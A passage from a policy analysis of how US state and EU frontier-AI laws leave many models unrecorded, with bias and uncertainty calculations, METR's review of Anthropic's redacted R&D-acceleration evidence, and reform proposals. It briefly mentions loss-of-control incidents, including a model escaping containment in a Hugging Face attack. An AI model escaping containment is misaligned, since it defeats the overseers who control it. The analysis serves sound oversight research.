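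The yearly reports are further behind. Anthropic followed Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within the year, so a report on an incident involving Fable 5 could appear after the company had replaced it twice. The report could still show whether incidents are becoming more common, but would come too late to warn people about a particular model.

Developers must publish transparency reports by the time a model is released, so these reports don't have this problem at release. But they can still lag behind the model's first internal use. A developer that releases its models quickly therefore gives the public more current information than one that keeps them in-house for half a year, even if both comply fully.

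### Why legislators allow time

Companies need time to decide which of their models a law covers, write procedures, train staff and collect records they may not have kept before. Simmons & Simmons calls the EU's rule for older models sensible for this reason. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the delay until 2027 gives developers more time to assess their obligations and comply.

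The EU's first year without fines is easier to defend than the long grace period for older models. The Commission published the Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, only 23 days before the duties began, and companies could hardly have followed its detailed guidance before then. The Society for Computers and Law (SCL)'s *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* says the Commission expected providers to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff during that first year.

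Regulators also need time to prepare. The European Commission used the year to set up enforcement teams and procedures. New York has to create an office and a confidential channel for reports, and Illinois has to do much of this within an emergency management agency. A law that took effect before officials could receive or protect the reports would put sensitive information at risk.

Illinois's law also depends on auditors, and few firms are likely to meet both of its conditions: experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and no financial interest in the company they audit. A large developer must hire an auditor each year from 2028, but the law sets no deadline within the year for the audit report. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, so the first ones may not become public until 2029.

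The case for delaying the Illinois frameworks is much weaker. The major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily when California gave them three months to comply. Illinois gave the same companies almost a year and a half.

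## How the gaps distort what assessors can learn

Most of the records that the laws require are confidential, and companies can redact the public ones. Even an assessor who could read every unredacted record that California, New York, Illinois and the EU collect would learn nothing from them about a model for which no law required a record.

The table below applies the laws, as they will stand in 2028 if nobody amends them, to four invented models. The large company has several billion dollars of revenue, and the small laboratory has $20 million. Both have signed the EU's Code of Practice. Neither the large company nor the foreign developer has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The three released models are available in all three states and in the EU, and the foreign developer's model has a license that qualifies for the EU's open-source exemption.

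| Model | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US company's released model, 6 × 10^25 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Notification, technical documentation, Model Report, training summary, copyright policy, incident reports |
| The same model, used only inside the company | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Disputed, possibly nothing |
| Small laboratory's released model, 2 × 10^26 | Basic transparency report, incident reports | Same as California | Same as California, no audit | Same as for the large company's released model |
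| Foreign open-weight model, 8 × 10^24 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Training summary, copyright policy |

The three state laws require records on only one of the four models, and those records need not include any safety test results. The EU rules are much better because they require full documentation on two models. But they require no test results on the open-weight model and perhaps nothing on the internal one. If the large company kept its released model out of Europe, no law would require a record on that model either.

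Even if the large company had a bigger model and therefore needed a framework, the assessor would have no test results for the model at 6 × 10^25. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a law under which companies are trusted to disclose their evidence and public bodies have the power to verify it. For three of these four models, state officials would have no disclosure to verify.

### Why the missing models are not a random sample

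The laws select AI models by compute, revenue, release, license and date, all of which are related to things an assessor wants to measure. Estimates about all models based on these records therefore have selection bias, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Pollsters can estimate the views of millions of people from about a thousand interviews because they choose the people at random. An assessor could make similar estimates about AI models if a lottery decided which ones needed a record.

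The models most likely to be missing from the records are efficient ones, including many of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, and those that are unreleased, open-weight, very new or built by laboratories with little revenue. Any of these traits could affect how often incidents occur, with some raising the rate and others lowering it. An experimental model inside a company might cause more incidents than a finished product, while an efficient model with few users might cause fewer. Assessors can't determine these effects from the records, because the records don't cover the missing models.

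Even an incident that does happen may never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a public incident database as a series of six filters. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize it as an AI failure, someone must record it, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's scope. The losses multiply. If each filter lets 80 percent of incidents through, only about a quarter survive all six:

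0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

Assessors have a good chance of hearing about dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim who complains loudly, but less chance of hearing about incidents that governments keep quiet for national security reasons.

Mandatory reporting helps with one of these filters, because developers must disclose any reportable incident they know of. But it makes the scope filter much stricter, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

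### How wide the uncertainty is

Suppose 40 capable models exist and the laws require records on ten of them. Two of the ten had a serious incident, so the observed rate is 20 percent. Applying that rate to all 40 gives an estimate of eight models with incidents, which is reliable only if the ten are representative of the 40.

The records don't support that conclusion. If none of the other 30 models had an incident, the true figure is two out of 40, or 5 percent. If all 30 did, it is 32 out of 40, or 80 percent. Anything in between is also consistent with the records. In general, where c is the coverage and r is the observed rate:

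c × r ≤ true rate ≤ c × r + (1 − c)

The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of calculation, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends it for AI incident databases. In the formula above, the gap between the two limits is 1 − c whatever the observed rate, so investigating the ten covered models more thoroughly would not narrow it.

| Coverage | Observed rate | Lowest possible true rate | Highest possible true rate |
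|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 75% | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| 95% | 20% | 19% | 24% |

An assessor can narrow the range by assuming something about the missing models. If their incident rate is between half and twice the observed 20 percent, the true overall rate is between 12.5 and 35 percent. This range is far more useful, but the assumption has to come from outside the records, and someone who doubts it can reject the result.

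The range is also too optimistic because it assumes that developers reported every incident on the ten covered models. If developers missed incidents on two of the eight apparently clean models, the highest possible rate rises from 80 to 85 percent.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the total is 40. Developers below the thresholds don't have to tell the states that their models exist, and a regulator may have no power to ask until it is clear that the law applies. Without the total, the assessor can't calculate c or the limits. If there could be anywhere from 15 to 100 capable models, two known incidents among ten covered models are consistent with any rate from 2 to 92 percent.

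Of the roughly 18 known models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's May 2026 data, three exceeded the state threshold, so coverage was about 17 percent. Even if none of those three had a serious incident, up to 83 percent of the 18 could have had one.

### Incidents without a measure of use

The number of incidents per model is a crude measure, because one model may do a million times as much work as another. Incidents per task or per hour of operation would be a better rate. SB 53 requires incident reports to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but not how much work the model was doing. California's yearly reports could therefore show that incidents doubled without showing whether use also doubled.

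Public databases have the same weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogs failures of AI agents, acknowledges that it samples public disclosures, not deployed systems or agent runs. One independent research site supplies its largest block of records. The registry also could not establish what tools the agent had access to in any of its 487 records, so nobody can use it to find out whether agents with more access fail more often.

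Databases also usually omit the occasions when a safeguard worked. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* points out that aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses. Such reports let investigators compare how often errors occur with how often they cause harm. SB 53 doesn't require reports of thefts of model weights that injure nobody, so an assessor would learn of the rare theft that led to a death but not how many thefts preceded it.

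### Trends in capability and harm

An assessor who plots only released models can miss a change in the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an example. Progress has clearly sped up when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in capability, with Mythos, and otherwise improvement at the old rate. Adding the latest internal models also raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

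A delay between internal use and release does not always distort the trend in capabilities. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. If every model came out six months after its developer began using it, the best public score would stay about seven points below the best internal score, but it would rise at the correct rate.

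Estimates of the rate of progress become wrong when the delay before release changes. If the delay grows from two months to six over the course of a year, the public sees only eight months of progress in those twelve months, or about 9.3 points instead of 14. An assessor would report that progress had slowed by a third when it hadn't slowed. If companies instead started releasing models sooner, the assessor would report an acceleration that never happened.

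Trends in harm are even harder to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI agents, identifies two opposite biases in incident data drawn from press reports. People report more incidents when AI attracts more attention, but each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. The study also warns that companies' own misuse figures depend on how much the companies invest in detection and on criteria that change over time.

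Fixed thresholds add another bias. If developers learn to build strong models with less compute, the laws will cover fewer models each year. Suppose coverage falls from ten models to five while the incident rate among covered models rises from 20 to 40 percent. The state receives reports on two models in both years, so its count stays the same even though the rate has doubled.

### The link between compute and capability

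Assessors want to know how much compute a dangerous ability requires, partly to help legislators set thresholds. Records that exist only above a compute threshold are especially misleading for this question. Suppose five models reach the same worrying score on a test of biological knowledge, after training runs of 2 × 10^25, 5 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25, 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations. An assessor with records on all five would conclude that 2 × 10^25 operations are enough. If records exist only for the two models above 10^26, the assessor would put the figure at 2 × 10^26, which is ten times too high.

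Such records include only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they cannot show that an ability needs fewer. A legislator who consulted them would find every worrying model above the threshold and might conclude that the threshold was in the right place, though the records could not have shown otherwise.

In practice the states don't collect compute figures, so the assessor would have to get them from the EU's notifications. The EU's cutoff is lower, at 10^25 floating-point operations, so the notifications would cover all five models in the example if their providers sold them in Europe. The same problem would recur for abilities that a model can acquire with less training compute than that.

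### Comparing companies and countries

A company that looks hard for problems will usually find more of them. Suppose one developer detects 80 percent of its incidents and reports 12, while another detects 10 percent and reports three. The true totals are 15 and 30, so the developer that reported more incidents is the safer one. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns of this effect in its own data, where companies with mature disclosure programs are more visible.

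Differences in how companies use their models can also mislead. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* includes a formula for how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a difference completely. If one company's models have incidents twice as often as another's, the factor must be linked to both the company and the incidents by a ratio of at least:

2 + √(2 × 1) ≈ 3.4

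The amount of work that agents do without human approval might differ by that much between two laboratories, and the state laws don't require anyone to report it.

Unequal coverage also distorts comparisons between countries. For example, two countries might each have ten capable models. In the first, the laws cover six models, two of which had incidents, so the true share of models with incidents is between 20 and 60 percent. In the second, which mostly produces efficient open-weight models, the laws cover only one model, which had no incident, so the true share is between 0 and 90 percent. The second range contains the first, so an assessor can't tell which country has the better record, even though the raw count favors the second.

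### What companies disclose voluntarily

Companies already publish a lot that no law requires. Many developers release each new model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model and what they found. System cards don't depend on a compute threshold, so they can cover a model like the first one in the table. Some companies also publish risk reports that discuss models they haven't released.

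Voluntary records can narrow an assessor's uncertainty. In the example with 40 models, suppose developers voluntarily publish complete incident histories for 12 of the 30 uncovered models, and three of those 12 models had serious incidents. The assessor now knows about 22 models, five of which had serious incidents. The possible share of all 40 models with serious incidents narrows from 5–80 percent to 12.5–57.5 percent.

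The calculation works only if the histories are complete. A company that publishes only when its results look good would make the range narrower and wrong. An assessor also can't treat companies that disclose voluntarily as typical of those that don't.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too coarse to establish much, and Anthropic's summary of the results counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone. Its own later tests of the model persuaded it, along with the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key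 field.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also found that the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, all of which Anthropic summarized without publishing the underlying data. Better survey design wouldn't solve this problem.

Anthropic's August report shows how an accurate summary can leave out what matters. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

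The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy used it to define a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Readers of the public report learned whether the company thought it had crossed that threshold, but not how close it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

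METR could find these weaknesses only because Anthropic gave it the private material. A company that publishes no risk report can't have its report criticized, so an assessor who judged companies by the criticism they attract would favor the secretive ones.

### What outside evaluators can add

Outside evaluators can test some models that the laws don't cover. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

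This helps with models like the second one in the table, for which the laws may require nothing. It helps much less with small laboratories, because all four participants are among the world's best-known technology companies. Anyone can test the foreign open-weight model, but only after its release.

In the document where it published figures on its use of AI in research, Anthropic also proposed embedding evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the figures. If several companies did this, assessors would have better evidence on unreleased models than any of the four regimes now provides. However, the plan is voluntary, and METR ran into some of the limits of such access in the autumn of 2026.

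### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

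METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of models and methods.

| Basis of the estimate | Speedup over the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
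| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An assessor would need comparable internal data from other developers to choose between these explanations.

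The choice greatly affects what people infer from the report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Some progress comes from adding compute, so algorithms must improve at more than twice their old rate. Discovering better algorithms takes labor and computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, these two inputs matter equally, so researchers' work must speed up by the square of the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up.

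Suppose growth in compute supplied 40 percent of earlier progress and continued at the same rate. If total progress doubled, algorithmic progress must have sped up by a factor of (2 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 2.7, and researchers' work by a factor of about 7. Cotra's own estimate for researchers' work is about 10, because she also expects good ideas to become harder to find. If the true overall speedup were only 1.4, the factors would be about 1.7 for algorithmic progress and 2.8 for researchers' work. Including or excluding other developers' models in the index can therefore change the estimated speedup in researchers' work by more than a factor of two.

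METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, so an assessor who tracked only compute would have missed it. Yet readers can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI, because Anthropic redacted them, as Cotra points out.

Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions removed most of METR's best evidence, as well as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate aim, but the facts that best explain rapid progress are often the ones a competitor would most like to have. The evidence, like the models, is therefore not missing at random.

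Publishing the redacted evidence wouldn't have settled the matter either. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain about it.

METR's view was also limited, because it lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed this change and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. It acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticized redactions.

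Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. A week later, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

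METR's assessment is still much better evidence than a company's own statement, because METR is independent, examined the internal data, reached a conclusion that was awkward for a company calling for a slower pace, and disclosed how much it had to leave out. But an assessor has to trust METR's judgment, can't reanalyze the data, and has no equivalent for other developers. Chan and Huamani (2026) observe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, that most of what people know about the technology and its risks comes from the AI companies themselves.

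### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best-known scientific assessment of AI, had even less to draw on. It came out in February and used evidence published before December 2025. No state law was in force by then, so the report could not use anything produced under those laws, and most of the EU records were confidential.

The report finds that the evidence on emerging risks is uneven. There is robust empirical evidence for some, such as harm from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but gaps remain for others that future research should fill. The report also warns that tests before release do not reliably predict a model's real-world performance or risks, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". It notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

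Researchers can study fake videos and software flaws without a developer's help, which may be one reason the evidence on them is stronger. Loss of control is much harder to study from outside because the relevant events may happen on a company's own servers. The state laws require evidence on this risk, but mostly from developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds.

The evaluation gap makes the missing incident reports more important. Tests don't predict real-world behavior well, so an assessor can't reliably estimate from test results how often an uncovered model would cause harm, and needs evidence from actual use. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues identified shortages of public information about testing and what happens after release, as well as about data acquisition and companies' safety practices. SB 53 addresses safety practices and testing much more directly than what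 happens after release.

### When partial coverage may be enough

The missing models arguably matter less than one would expect from their number, because a few companies build most of the strongest models and serve most of their users. If the laws cover those companies well, an assessor might understand most of the risk even without records on dozens of minor models.

In the example with 40 models, suppose the ten covered ones handle 90 percent of all use. Coverage is then 90 percent by use, compared with 25 percent by number of models. If models with a serious incident account for 20 percent of use within the covered group, their share of use across all 40 models must be between 18 and 28 percent. For harms that grow with use, such as bad advice or everyday fraud, that range might be narrow enough to guide policy.

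The argument also works fairly well for questions about how companies behave, because a large developer must publish a framework if it has even one model above the state threshold. An assessor who wants to know how the leading developers protect unreleased weights could therefore learn a lot from a few documents.

The argument is weaker for questions about particular models, because a law can cover a company and still miss some of its best models, as the state laws do with Anthropic. For released models, the argument is stronger under the EU's lower threshold, since a leading model is much more likely to exceed 10^25 than 10^26. The lower threshold doesn't settle the dispute over internal models.

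Computing power is also less concentrated than the argument might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta together probably had less than half. These companies could still have nearly all of the best models, because compute is not the same as capability, but other organizations have a great deal of hardware with which to catch up. Epoch AI also thinks the leading laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years, which would strengthen the case for partial coverage.

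Concentration offers the least reassurance about catastrophes, because one model could be enough to cause one. Suppose each of the 30 uncovered models had an independent 1 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26 percent

That figure would be the same if the 30 models handled half of the world's use of AI or a hundredth of it.

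## Proposals to close the gaps and what they would cost

Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 contain most of the changes now under discussion. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a list of duties it thinks governments should place on developers. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the US House of Representatives. The table compares the two proposals, neither of which is law, with California's statute.

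| | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Company test for full duties | Over $500 million of revenue in the previous year | Over $500 million a year of AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year of AI research and development | Over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months |
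| Developers that fail the company test | Basic transparency report, incident reports | Nothing | Transparency report, incident reports |
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Models in internal use | Confidential summaries, by default every three months | Public report every six months, if the model is substantially riskier | Confidential summaries, by default every three months |
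| Who can change the thresholds | Legislature | An agency would review them yearly | Commerce Department, upward only |

### Lowering the compute threshold

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, the company called the state threshold of 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models. Its June framework lowers the threshold to 10^25 and adds the company test in the table. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the same scope in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

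Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations, would raise the number of models in scope from three to about 18 by Epoch AI's May 2026 count, before applying the company test. It would cover a large company's model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, for which no state now requires a record. It would still exclude DeepSeek-V3 and any other model below 10^25. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, models with a given capability would stay in scope for only about two years longer than under the current threshold.

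Anthropic's version has no lower tier, so it would also reduce coverage of smaller developers if it replaced the state laws rather than adding to them. State law requires a laboratory with $20 million of revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. Anthropic's framework would require nothing of that laboratory unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

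Anthropic's framework would not clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack because, like SB 53, it counts loss of control as an incident only when it causes death or bodily injury. The framework predates the attack, and Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's later draft bill does deal with containment failures. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, since it drops the injury requirement but keeps the 10^26 threshold, and so would not cover an escape by a more efficient model that falls below it. A legislator who wanted reports on such attacks would have to combine elements of Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act.

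### David Sacks's objection

Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill on October 16. The next day David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized its 10^25 threshold. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

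He would be right about a bill that used compute alone. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million at the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. If computing gets 30 percent cheaper each year, the same run will cost about $2.6 million in four years:

$11 million × 0.7^4 ≈ $2.6 million

Many startups could afford that. If a ten-person compliance team costs $4 million a year, it would then cost more than the model.

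The objection mostly fails if the bill also has a company-size test. A startup with $50 million of revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no obligations under the June framework, however much compute it used. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. The draft therefore probably has a size test, but this evidence is indirect, and Cimino also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law.

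Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it supports exempt companies below a certain size, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

Sacks's case is stronger for established software companies. Suppose a company earns $600 million a year from AI features and fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The law would cover this company if it counted the original training, as SB 53 appears to when it defines a frontier model, and treated fine-tuning as developing a model. It could also cover many other large software companies. The framework defines neither "develop" nor "AI-derived revenue", so a bill based on it would need to specify whether adapting another company's model counts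 as developing one.

### Spending tests

Obernolte and Trahan first used a revenue test like California's. Their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, placed binding duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill relies mainly on spending instead. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over the previous 36 months.

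The federal test would require companies to check their status on the first day of every month, which would remove most of the delay in the state revenue test. The developer in the earlier example, which starts earning $50 million a month in July 2026, would not count as large in California until January 2028. Under the federal test, it would qualify on September 1, 2026, if it had already spent the $1 billion. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, once the law's first year was over.

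The bill still requires a developer to have some revenue to be in the upper tier. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion and spent half of it, but had nothing to sell, would stay in the lower tier. It would have to publish a transparency report when it released a model, but the report's risk section covers only assessments made under a framework, and the laboratory wouldn't need to have a framework. Replacing "and" with "or" in the definition of the upper tier would bring in the laboratory, along with every frontier developer that had more than $50 million of revenue and little spending. Deleting the revenue condition would bring in the laboratory without adding those developers.

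Both proposals apply their company tests only after a developer has passed a compute threshold. A law could drop that threshold and cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI development. It would reach models trained with compute below the threshold, as well as unreleased models, because a company's status would no longer depend on any single training run. Michigan's pending bill, which bases its test on computing costs, comes closest to this.

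Such a law would need another way to choose which models to report on, since a company of that size may train hundreds. It could adapt a rule from Anthropic's framework, which would require a system card when a developer deploys a covered model for general access and the model meets one of two conditions. Either it is materially more capable than the developer's earlier models in a listed risk category, or it has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. If the rule applied to every model in serious use, with no compute test, it would cover the best efficient model and exclude most experiments.

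Spending is also fairly easy to audit. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. But a $1 billion threshold would miss a small team that distilled a dangerous model for $5 million, and officials would struggle to verify the budget of a laboratory in Beijing. The threshold could also cover a bank or carmaker that spent heavily on AI for its own narrow purposes, unless the law limited the duties to general-purpose models.

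### Capability triggers

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposes simply widening the laws' scope. It argues that covering too many models imposes a "compliance tax" of frameworks, audits and reports on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and that a regime meant for exceptional models loses focus as it expands to ordinary ones. It accepts that covering too few models is also a problem, and proposes defining the covered models by their capabilities. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write the definition with the private sector and update it regularly.

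A capability trigger would directly cover capable models made by distillation, pruning (removing parts of a trained network), or quantization (storing its parameters less precisely). These techniques can preserve much of a large model's ability in one that is cheaper to run. The trigger would not cover a harmless model, even if its training used a lot of compute.

If coverage depends on a model's test results, someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. If the duty to test applies only to covered models, a developer can avoid it by not testing. A company also can't know before training whether it will have duties, and avoiding that uncertainty was one of the main reasons for basing coverage on compute.

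Legislators could apply the duties in two stages. Developers of models above a low compute threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, would have to run a standard set of tests, and the results would determine which developers take on the full duties. If 150 models a year exceeded the threshold and testing each one cost $50,000, the screening would cost $7.5 million a year, most of it spent on models that turned out to be harmless. These figures are illustrative, and thorough tests of biological or hacking skills can cost far more.

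Test results are also noisier than compute figures. Suppose a law covers any model that answers more than 50 of 100 questions correctly, and a model has a 55 percent chance on each question. It will score 50 or lower about 18 percent of the time. A developer that ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score would escape with a probability of about 45 percent:

1 − 0.82^3 ≈ 0.45

Developers can also lower a score less openly, by giving the model poor tools or little time to reason. An independent tester with fixed instructions would reduce both problems, but few such testers exist. OpenAI also published a proposal for federal rules in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified preemption of state laws far more fully than measurement methods, threshold definitions or the institutions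 that would do the assessments. Most of what the proposed regime needed to function did not exist yet. Anthropic's framework also leaves a capability threshold to be considered later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

Compute will therefore probably remain the first test for some time. The Center for Data Innovation's proposal would work better for adding or removing particular models than for replacing that test entirely.

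### Changing the tests without a new law

A regulator with the power to designate models could add an efficient model that falls below the threshold as soon as its abilities became known. The European Commission has this power, but US states don't. An American version could let officials require records on such a model if outside tests or an employee's report showed that it matched models above the threshold. Only a few developers would bear the cost. Officials would still need to know that the model existed, so designation would work best for released models.

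The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) calls the thresholds adjustable as technology evolves, which overlooks this restriction. The official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting a threshold. These advances let developers build the same model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official could only leave it unchanged or raise it, which would widen the gap.

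The restriction does protect small companies from an official who wants to regulate everyone. It also fits the concern that cheaper computing will push too many mediocre models over a fixed threshold. Allowing the threshold to move in both directions, with public notice and a limit on each change, would offer much of the same protection. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with procedural and judicial safeguards against too much discretion.

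Anthropic's draft bill appears more rigid than the company's framework. According to Hashim, the bill does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations in one situation. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the Secretary specified otherwise, the order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A distilled model trained with 10^24 operations could therefore be subject to an emergency order, even though its developer had never been required to give the government a transparency report on it.

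### Registers of developers and models

The disclosure statements that New York will require from January 2027 will create a public register of large frontier developers. Officials will at least know which of these companies to question, but the register won't include smaller developers.

The FRONTIER Act would create a stricter national version. A large frontier developer would need a current statement, renewed every year, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The penalty for going without one would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is under 2 percent of the $225 million training run used as an example earlier, so the public list and the threat of other enforcement would probably matter more than the fine.

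Neither register lists models. Anthropic's proposal would require each safety framework to identify the covered models it applies to, which might produce a partial public list. A full register would give each model a number and record its developer, estimated training compute, any parent model, the date staff started using it and the date of release. Developers already have these facts, and an entry might take a few hours to prepare.

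A register would give assessors the total number of models, which they now lack. In the earlier example, learning that the total was 40 would narrow the range of possible incident rates from 2–92 percent to 5–80 percent.

A register would also let an agency choose models at random. Suppose officials drew 15 of the 40 registered models, investigated each, and found serious incidents in three. They could estimate with 95 percent confidence that between about 7 and 45 percent of all the registered models had serious incidents. If they had instead investigated 15 models that the law covered because of their size or release, the same finding would show only that the share was between 7.5 and 70 percent. Investigating 15 randomly chosen models properly would cost much more than running the register, but no more than investigating the 15 covered by the law.

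The register would include only the models that met its definition. It could use a lower threshold than the reporting duties, so that a developer filed one line on a model trained with 10^25 operations and a full report on one trained with 10^26. Companies would have good reason to worry about confidentiality, since a list of unreleased models and their training compute would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. A state could keep the entries confidential and publish only totals. The register would still miss small developers that ignored the law.

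### Notice before release

A register helps with unreleased models only if companies must file before release. The simplest rule would require companies to file a short notice when they begin a training run above the threshold, and another when their staff start using the model for ordinary work. The EU already requires providers to send the Commission a compute estimate, often before training starts. A state could ask for a copy of that estimate, which would cost companies that sell in Europe almost nothing.

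For the model whose timeline is given above, a notice of first internal use would have reached California in early May, about two months before the incident report. Officials could then have asked what tests the company had run.

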